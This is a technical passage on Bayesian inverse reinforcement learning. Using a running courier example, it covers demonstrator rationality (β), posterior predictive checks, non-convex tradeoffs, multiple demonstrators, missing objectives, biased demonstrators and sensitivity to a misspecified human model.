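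The resulting β is partly a convention because it depends on the units used for each objective. For the courier that takes C 30 per cent of the time, the entries of βw are 3.04 for speed and 1.95 for safety. If the analyst records safety in numbers ten times larger, the safety entry becomes 0.195 and β falls from 5.0 to 3.2, although the courier behaves as before. Estimates of β from studies with different units are therefore not comparable.

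Two choices also cannot test the model, because two unknowns can usually fit two frequencies exactly. Testing it requires a third choice at a different exchange rate. Even then, a low estimate of β may reflect an objective the analyst left out rather than a careless demonstrator.

### A prior on the demonstrator's mistakes

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, treat both the reward and the demonstrator's policy as unknown. They put a prior on rewards and, for each reward, a second prior on the policies a demonstrator with that reward might follow. The posterior for the reward averages over those policies. The second prior could describe any kind of imperfect behaviour, but they use Boltzmann policies, so it reduces to a prior on β. They choose a Gamma(1, 1) distribution, the exp(−β) prior from the courier example.

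Their basic sampler proposes a reward and a β from the prior, computes the resulting policy, and accepts or rejects the pair. Because the proposals already follow the prior, the acceptance ratio should contain only the likelihoods. The published algorithm also divides by the prior density, which cancels the prior and makes all positive values of β equally probable in advance. For a courier that faces only choice 1, the posterior would then not be a probability distribution, because its total would be infinite. The extra division may be only a slip in the published text.

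Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested the sampler on random decision processes and random mazes, averaging over 100 runs. They computed the best policy for the inferred reward and measured how much value it lost under the true reward. This policy clearly outperformed the demonstrator's own, even when the demonstrator was nearly optimal. A second sampler, which also inferred the rewards the demonstrator had received along the way, performed worse. Three older methods, including a version of Ramachandran and Amir's, did no better on average than the demonstrator.

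The experiment shows that an analyst can learn a useful reward without knowing β, but not how much estimating β helped. An apprentice with a roughly correct reward can beat a noisy demonstrator simply by avoiding random mistakes. The comparison with Ramachandran and Amir's method is also unfair, because Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis implemented it without the likelihood's normaliser.

### When β varies

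A single β may not describe every demonstrator or every situation. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assume that all demonstrators share a reward but give each one its own β and its own bias, which is added to the reward weights. Their method estimates the shared reward, the β values and the biases together by maximum likelihood. Demonstrators with a low β have less influence on the shared reward.

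In grid worlds with five demonstrators each, the resulting policies performed 30 per cent better on average than those from a standard maximum entropy method. The improvement was especially large when the demonstrators had strong biases but chose precisely, so much of it probably came from the bias terms. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true reward maximises the likelihood, but other rewards do too. A shared reward of zero could fit the data if bias accounted for all of each demonstrator's behaviour, so they penalise large biases in their more complex experiments.

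If couriers share the same weights, one courier's choices can help estimate another's β. Suppose the first courier has faced both choices, which gives a speed weight of w = 0.61, and a second has faced only choice 1 and takes A 60 per cent of the time. If the second courier has the same weights, their β is 1.8. But β = 5 with a speed weight of 0.54 would fit their choices equally well. We can't tell from choice 1 alone whether the second courier is less reliable or has different priorities.

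Reliability can also depend on the situation. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, makes β a weighted sum of the same state features that determine the reward. With only one demonstrator, swapping the reward weights and the reliability weights leaves every probability unchanged, so the analyst cannot tell which is which. Lerner therefore assumes that several people share a reward. The only test so far is a preliminary grid-world experiment.

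In *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022), letting expertise vary by state did not improve performance in three of four experiments, but it was important in the fourth, where the task required several skills and the noise depended on the state. When the data are comparisons, *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) lets β depend on both the person and the question, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts β to give less weight to answers that probably reflect a bias.

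Weights are hardest to infer when β varies between objectives. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each objective its own β to represent how much attention the demonstrator pays to it. The behaviour then depends only on the product of each weight and its β. For example, a person who carries a cup past a laptop at varying distances may not care about the laptop, or may care but be concentrating on keeping the cup upright. Requiring the weights to sum to one no longer separates them from β, because there are as many unknown β values as objectives.

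In their solution, the robot looks for objectives whose values vary unusually widely across demonstrations, tells the demonstrator which one it is uncertain about, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. The inference then uses a high β for that objective in the new demonstrations and a low β in the old ones.

Merker and colleagues tested the requests on 12 people who were guiding a robot arm. The learned reward improved by 0.021 on a normalised scale when the robot named the neglected objective. The reward worsened by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 when the robot showed its current behaviour. The improvement is small and comes from the explanation and the adjusted β values combined. The robot also always named the right objective, which might not happen in practice. A request to pay attention to safety could also make people exaggerate how much they care about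 it.

### Reporting a range

If β remains uncertain, the analyst can report which conclusions depend on it:

1. State the units and the constraint on the weights.
2. Turn a judgement about mistakes into a range for β. For example, if the courier would take a route that is worse by 0.5 between 1 and 40 per cent of the time, β is between 0.8 and 9.2.
3. Repeat the inference at several values across the range, such as 1, 2, 5 and 10, with the same prior on the weights.
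4. For each value, give the probability of every conclusion that matters and the likelihood at the best-fitting weights.
5. If a conclusion changes, find the β at which it does.

The table applies this to two records. In the first, the courier took A on 150 of 200 trips and never faced choice 2. The second adds 200 trips with choice 2, and the courier took C on 60 of them. The fit is the likelihood at the best-fitting w divided by the highest likelihood at any β.

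| Assumed β | C better than D, choice 1 only | Fit, choice 1 only | C better than D, both choices | Fit, both choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99% | 0.83 | 2% | 3 × 10⁻¹² |
| 2 | over 99% | 1 | under 0.1% | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 5 | under 0.1% | 1 | under 0.1% | 1 |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 1 | under 0.1% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

From choice 1 alone, the analyst can safely report that a unit of speed is worth more than one unit of safety, since that holds at all four values of β. Whether it is worth more than two units depends on β, and the fit barely helps to choose between the four values. Averaging over β would hide this dependence by giving a single probability, such as the 75 or 95 per cent from the earlier priors.

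The answer changes at β = 3.3. At that value, a courier choosing between routes that differ by 0.5 takes the worse one 16 per cent of the time. People who know the courier can probably judge whether it makes mistakes more or less often than that, even if they have no opinion about β.

With both choices, D is very probably better than C at every β in the table, and only values of β near 5 fit the record well. Even a short trial of choice 2 would therefore have been useful.

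## When one weight vector cannot explain the behaviour

The posterior can't show that every weight vector explains the behaviour badly, because Bayes' rule rescales it to sum to one however low the likelihoods are. For the courier that takes B and then C, the posterior with β = 5 and a uniform prior still has a peak, at w = 0.65. Even at that peak, the model gives the two choices a joint probability of only 8 per cent, while tossing a coin for each choice would produce them 25 per cent of the time.

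The demonstrator may not be using a weighted sum of its objectives, or the data may come from several demonstrators. The analyst may have left out an objective, or the demonstrator may have a bias that the model ignores.

### A route that no weights favour

Suppose choice 1 has a third route, E, with returns of (0.4, 0.4). E scores 0.4 under every w, while the better of A and B always scores at least 0.5, so no weights make E the best route. If the courier takes E every time, the likelihood is highest at w = 0.5, where A and B together are least attractive. The table gives the results for 200 trips and a uniform prior.

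| Assumed β | Standard deviation of w | Highest probability the model can give E |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.289 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.290 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.233 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.155 |

At β = 10 the analyst would report with great confidence that one unit of speed is worth one unit of safety. But the same model gives the observed choice a probability of at most 0.155, less than half its probability under random choice. An apprentice that acted on these weights would take A or B and never E.

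If the analyst estimates β together with w, the estimate of β falls towards zero. After 200 trips, its posterior mean is about 0.07 (with a uniform prior on β), and the posterior for w is almost as wide as the prior. This result is less misleading than a falsely precise estimate of w, but the model describes a perfectly predictable courier as one that chooses at random.

### Posterior predictive checks

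A posterior predictive check compares the observed behaviour with behaviour simulated from the fitted model. The analyst draws a value of w from the posterior, simulates a record of choices from the same options, and repeats this many times. If the observed record contains 20 trips along E and β = 10, the simulated records contain about three trips along E on average. The probability that a simulated record contains 20 is below 1 in 10¹⁶, so the model fails the check.

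A failed check can also mean that the computation went wrong, as *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) points out, and the check does not distinguish a bad sampler from a bad model. With two or three objectives, the analyst can rule out the sampler as the cause by computing the posterior on a grid.

Passing the check may mean little. The analyst fitted w to the number of times the courier took A, 15 in 20, so comparing that number tests almost nothing. The analyst needs a statistic that fitting w does not automatically match, such as the number of A's in the morning and in the afternoon, the length of the longest run of A's, or the choices at another exchange rate.

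A failed check also gives little guidance on how to build a better model, as *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) observes. One response is to keep the model and widen the posterior by discounting the likelihood. *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (2024) uses the checks to decide how much to discount it. When the model is wrong, the posterior can concentrate too tightly around a "pseudo-true" value, the one whose predictions are closest to the data. In the paper's experiments, the wrong model seemed to make the posterior too narrow without moving its centre much. Widening would not fix the analysis of route E, because a wider posterior around 0.5 still contains no weight that favours E.

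### Nonlinear tradeoffs

Researchers often assume linear scalarisation without testing it. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* at least states the assumption, listing among its conditions that a weight vector governs the preferences.

The assumption that one weight vector explains the behaviour is safer when the demonstrator cares about average returns and can randomise. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that every Pareto-optimal policy is then best under some weights. (A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is at least as good on every objective and better on one.) With two objectives, the best available tradeoffs lie on straight lines between neighbouring deterministic policies, according to *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024). Tossing a coin between A and B returns (0.5, 0.5) on average, which beats E on both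 objectives. A courier that still prefers E must care about how each trip turns out, not just the average.

If the courier can't randomise, E is Pareto-optimal but lies in a dent between A and B. A weighted sum never selects such a point, because linear scalarisation recovers only the convex parts of the set of best tradeoffs. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this limitation well established.

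The remedy is a score that penalises doing very badly on one objective. *ParetoChat* (2026), for example, simulates decision-makers who minimise a weighted sum of squared distances from an ideal point. With the ideal at (1, 1), route A has a penalty of 1 − w, B has w, and E has 0.36 whatever w is, so E is best when w is between 0.36 and 0.64. At w = 0.5 and β = 10, this model gives E a probability of 0.67 instead of 0.155. Tossing a coin between A and B would average a penalty of 0.5 per trip, compared with 0.36 for E, so this courier has no reason to randomise.

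Tchebycheff scalarisation instead scores each route only by its largest weighted shortfall from the ideal. At w = 0.5, this shortfall is 0.3 for E and 0.5 for the other two routes. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) finds that a smooth version works better than weighted sums when the Pareto front is non-convex, but still has trouble when the front also has gaps.

A nonlinear score has no single exchange rate between objectives. Under the squared-distance score with w = 0.5, a small gain in speed is worth an equal gain in safety at (0.4, 0.4), but only a sixth as much safety at (0.9, 0.4), where the courier's speed is already close to its target. The analyst should report the exchange rate at the points that matter for the decision.

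Some demonstrators also care about what happened earlier, like a courier who takes a fast street only after two safe ones. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, replace the reward function with a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks past events, and search for the machine with the highest posterior probability.

*Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) studies agents whose utility is a concave function of how often they visit each state. Standard inference methods can rule out such an agent's true reward even when the analyst knows its complete policy.

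### Several demonstrators in one record

Suppose one courier takes A on all 20 trips and another takes B on all 20. If the analyst pools the trips and assumes β = 5, the posterior for w has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.03, which describes neither courier. Checking the total number of A's doesn't reveal the problem, because the pooled model correctly predicts 20 in 40 trips. Checking each courier separately does, because the model predicts about ten A's for each.

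The analyst therefore needs to know who made which trip. Without that information, 20 A's and 20 B's fit one indifferent courier as well as two determined ones. (If the record preserves the order of the trips, long runs of the same route may give the two couriers away.)

With labelled records, the analyst can infer the number of demonstrator types from the data. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) does this with a Dirichlet process mixture. Under its prior, each new trajectory joins an existing type with probability proportional to the number of trajectories already in it, or starts a new type with probability proportional to a constant α. The sampler proposes a type for each trajectory and accepts or rejects it according to how well that type's reward explains the trajectory. It then updates each type's reward with a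 Metropolis–Hastings step that uses the gradient of the posterior, and repeats both steps.

For the two couriers, α = 1 gives one type and two types equal prior probability. With a uniform prior on each type's w, the trips are about 3 × 10¹¹ times as probable with two types as with one, because a single w would have to give every trip a probability of one half.

Choi and Kim tested the method on a simulated highway with three drivers. Two drove fast and avoided collisions, one in the left lane and one in the right, while the third drove slowly and tried to collide with other cars. From three trajectories per driver, the method found 3.1 to 3.3 types on average. The policies it learned fell short of the best by about 0.35, compared with 0.52 when the researchers analysed each trajectory separately. An older clustering method, which needs a maximum number of types in advance, fell short by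 4.53 with the correct maximum of three and by 0.89 with six. Choi and Kim attribute this to the older method getting stuck in poor solutions.

They also recorded four styles of play in the game *Mario Bros*, with three trajectories each. The method put one of the 12 trajectories in the wrong group, and it found five types instead of four because it split the player who hunted enemies and avoided coins into two types. Both had a weight of 1.00 on killing enemies, but their weights on collecting coins were −1.00 and −0.42. An analyst who read the weights would still see that both types hunted enemies.

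A July 2026 replication, *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, had mixed results on a grid of 100 squares with coloured objects. It measured agreement with the true grouping on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With two types of demonstrator and ten trajectories each, the sampler reached a perfect score after 500 rounds. After 300 rounds with the same settings, it had three types and a score of 0.46, so stopping early would have given the wrong answer. Grouping demonstrators is much easier than estimating what they value, and the run that grouped them perfectly still produced the badly estimated weights described earlier.

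With three types, the score was 0.58 on one grid and 0.48 on another. The first grid had no blue objects, so demonstrators who liked blue and disliked red could only avoid red, and their paths overlapped with those of demonstrators who liked black. Changing α did not help on this grid, which suggests that the two types behaved too similarly to be told apart. The second grid had all the relevant colours, but the sampler kept merging the same two types. The paper states that the sampler found three types in every run, but it also reports that the three groups appeared only briefly on the second grid.

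The courier example shows how easily this happens. At β = 5, couriers with w = 0.55 and w = 0.65 take A on about 12 and 16 of 20 trips, with a standard deviation of about 2 in each case, so many pairs of records would look alike. If tastes vary continuously, sorting couriers into types may be the wrong approach. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, give each demonstrator its own reward and infer the distribution that all the rewards come from. The other couriers' trips then help estimate the weights of a courier with few trips, without assuming that they all have the same weights.

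All these methods assume that a demonstrator's reward stays the same within a trajectory. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) drops this assumption and uses context to infer which of several rewards applies at each step. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes a study that clustered students by their behaviour, but notes that most such methods cannot handle large continuous state spaces.

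Demonstrators with different weights may still obey the same rules. If every courier avoids a street because the company has banned it, a model without the ban will attribute the detour to their weights, making them seem to care more about safety than they do. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, from May 2026, infers such bans together with the weights of each type of demonstrator. The algorithm considers banning places that no demonstrator visited. Banning one removes every route through it from the normaliser, which makes the observed routes more probable, and the algorithm adds the ban if the increase is large enough.

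In a small grid with ten trajectories from agents that prefer grass and ten from agents that prefer rock, the method identified the forbidden water squares. It also marked as forbidden some ordinary squares that neither type had any reason to cross. Fitting two types instead of one raised the average log-likelihood by only 0.033 per trajectory, or about 0.7 for all 20. The paper reports that the improvement is statistically significant across 50 runs, but in a single set of 20 trajectories it is too small to justify a second set of weights. The number of types must be fixed in advance, and the method returns a single best estimate rather than a posterior.

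### Objectives missing from the list

Suppose half the parcels are fragile and the analyst doesn't know it. The courier always takes the fast routes, A and C, with sturdy parcels and always takes B and D with fragile ones. The record shows A and C each chosen 50 per cent of the time, and the only way to fit both frequencies with weights on the simplex is to set β = 0. The courier never makes a mistake, but its choices look random because gentle handling is missing from the list of objectives.

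In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) use β to detect when no weight vector explains a person's behaviour. Their robot keeps a joint belief over the weights and β, with the weight vector fixed at length 1. If some weight vector explains the behaviour, the belief concentrates on that vector and a high β. If none does, the belief moves to the lowest values of β and the distribution over weights returns to the prior. The robot can then ask for clarification or ignore the input.

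In an experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm that carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot's model included three objectives: moving efficiently, staying close to the table and keeping away from a laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to the right weights with a high β. Combining all 12 still gave the right weights, but the most probable β was about 1, compared with about 100 for a good demonstration, because two people had come too close to the laptop. When people instead kept the cup away from their own bodies, an objective missing from the model, all weights were about equally plausible and the estimated β was very low.

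β was misleading in two further tests. In the first, the robot started from a different position, and some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. The robot confidently concluded that the laptop was what mattered. A missing objective that is correlated with a listed one can therefore produce the wrong weights and a high β. The opposite error occurred when people tried to keep the cup close to the table. The robot's formula added up the distance to the table over the whole path, so the best path dropped to the table at once and stayed there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so single demonstrations fitted the objective poorly even though it was on the list. The robot did identify the objective from all 12 demonstrations together.

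Bobu and colleagues then studied corrections, in which a person pushes the arm while it moves. They estimated β by comparing how hard the person pushed with the smallest push that would have changed the listed objectives by the same amount. A sideways push that lowers the cup only a little is an inefficient way to lower it, so the person probably wanted something else. In a test with 12 new participants, the robot either learned from every push or discounted pushes that the listed objectives explained poorly. When the relevant objective was missing, discounting gave significantly lower regret (p = 0.001) and participants reported less unwanted learning, although the robot still did not identify the missing objective. When the objective was on the list, there was no significant difference.

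The analyst cannot identify the cause from a low β alone, because route E, the fragile parcels and ordinary carelessness all produce one. The analyst should therefore look for a pattern in the apparent mistakes. Careless errors should be scattered, but this courier's "errors" correspond perfectly to the type of parcel. Adding gentle handling to the objectives then raises the estimate of β sharply, while adding an irrelevant objective should barely change it.

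### Demonstrators with a systematic bias

A demonstrator's behaviour may show no sign of its bias. For example, the courier can accept (0.6, 0.6) now or wait a step for choice 1, with a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose its true weight on speed is 0.9, but it considers only the present step. Waiting earns nothing immediately, so the courier always accepts, whatever its weights, and its behaviour carries no information about them.

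An analyst who assumes a far-sighted courier with β = 5 will infer the wrong weight. After 20 acceptances, the posterior puts 97 per cent probability on w between 0.4 and 0.6, and its density at the true value of 0.9 is about 15 million times lower than the uniform prior's. Estimating β doesn't help. Accepting is the best choice for any far-sighted courier with w between 1/3 and 2/3, so the estimate of β rises without limit and the model passes any check on these choices.

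The error shows up only when the analyst adds other evidence. In choice 1, where the trip ends immediately and short-sightedness has no effect, this courier would nearly always take A, which is hard to reconcile with w near 0.5. The analyst could then infer w from choice 1 and use the acceptances to infer the discount factor, which must be below about 2/3 to explain them.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found the same problem across many biases. They simulated people who were short-sighted, optimistic, overconfident in their control over random events, loss-averse, or concerned mainly with the best moment of an experience. Each bias changed one part of the equation for an action's value. They computed the exact posterior in 20 small random worlds with 64 possible rewards. Treating a biased person as a Boltzmann chooser with β = 10 often gave the true reward a lower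 probability than the prior did.

The model of the bias did not have to be exact. In many cases, knowing the type of bias but not its strength was enough to beat the Boltzmann assumption by a wide margin. For short-sighted people, even a model of the wrong kind of short-sightedness worked better than the Boltzmann assumption, such as one that assumed heavy discounting when the person planned a fixed number of steps ahead.

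Biased behaviour can be more informative than perfectly rational behaviour if the bias is modelled correctly. Chan and colleagues found that, with enough data, every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which they learned more from the biased person than from a rational one. They obtained a similar result in a driving simulation with four possible rewards.

| Planning horizon of the driver | Information gained about the reward (maximum 1.386) |
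|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.696 |
| 5 steps | 0.562 |
| 7 steps | 0.004 |

The driver with the longest horizon merged between two other cars whatever its reward was, so the observer learned almost nothing about that reward. The short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged. Their choice splits the possible rewards into two groups, and the information gain with a three-step horizon is close to 0.693 nats, the most that a single yes-or-no answer can provide. The short-sighted drivers are more informative only if the observer has the right model of them. Bias also does not always help, since the courier that accepts every time reveals less about its reward than a far-sighted one would.

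An analyst can also be wrong about which options the demonstrator had. If a courier that strongly values speed doesn't know about route A, it will take B every time, and the best-fitting w is 0. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts without noticing the cheap one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

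In simulations by Freedman and colleagues, such mistakes were often harmless, and the median regret was zero for every kind. If the person would have chosen the same option from either set, the errors can cancel on average, because swapping the real and assumed sets reverses the effect. Assuming too few options tended to make the robot overconfident in these simulations, but this can't be a general rule, since a choice from a set of one option carries no information. The worst results came when the robot's set contained the best option, the person's did not, and each set had options that the other lacked. The robot could then infer the opposite of the truth. Asking the courier which routes it knows would be a simple precaution.

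### When small errors in the model matter

No model of a demonstrator is exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging and one encouraging theorem about this for maximum-likelihood estimates. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model gives every action its true probability and grows as the model's probabilities move away from the true ones.

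The pessimistic theorem applies when actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any model, any set of demonstrations and any positive limit on the divergence, there is a demonstrator within that limit for whom the inferred reward has more than half the largest possible squared error. The proof changes the demonstrator's probabilities only in tiny intervals around the observed actions. These intervals hold almost none of the total probability, so even a huge change in density there barely affects the divergence, but the likelihood depends only on the density at the observed actions.

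Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the demonstrator would have to strongly prefer one exact steering angle to others almost identical to it. The proof also does not apply directly to a courier with two routes, because each route has a substantial probability, and changing either probability much would increase the divergence.

The positive theorem requires the log-probability of each action to be a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, for both the real demonstrator and the model. A constant c measures how sharply that function curves, and the expected squared error in the parameters is at most 2/c times the divergence averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. A model with lower divergence therefore has a tighter bound on the error.

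Choice 1 satisfies the condition. Suppose the courier has w = 0.61 and β = 5, and the analyst assumes β = 2 and infers w = 0.775. The squared error is 0.027. The divergence is 0.045 and c is 0.66, so the theorem bounds the squared error at 0.14. This bound is loose enough that an estimate of 0.97 would also satisfy it. The courier that can wait for a better choice violates the condition because its likelihood can have two peaks.

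Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for particular biases, but these bounds can be very loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, a true discount factor of 0.8 and an assumed one of 0.9, the bound is 20. A model with that divergence could give the demonstrator's usual action a probability of two in a billion.

Their experiments were more encouraging than the limits. In three grid worlds, they simulated demonstrators who underestimated randomness or were short-sighted, and the error in the reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence. They found a similar pattern in a spacecraft-landing game where the unknown was the landing pad's position.

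They then collected landings from 10 people, who tended to crash because they did not allow properly for gravity, and trained a program to imitate the group. As the assumed model moved from near-optimal play towards this program, the error in the inferred position fell steadily. The test was favourable because the model moved straight towards the program that stood in for the human, and there was only one number to infer. In practice, an analyst who corrects one bias may leave another in place, and the weights may not improve with every correction.

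*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) gives a guarantee of a similar form for an expert who acts on a slightly wrong reward. The learned reward transfers to new environments about as well as the expert does, apart from the usual sampling error.

These hopeful results concern models that are nearly right, so they are consistent with the finding that a wrong model can be worse than the prior. The short-sighted courier accepts every time, but the far-sighted model with the true weight of 0.9 and β = 5 gives acceptance a probability of only 0.26. The divergence is 1.35, thirty times that in the example with the wrong β.
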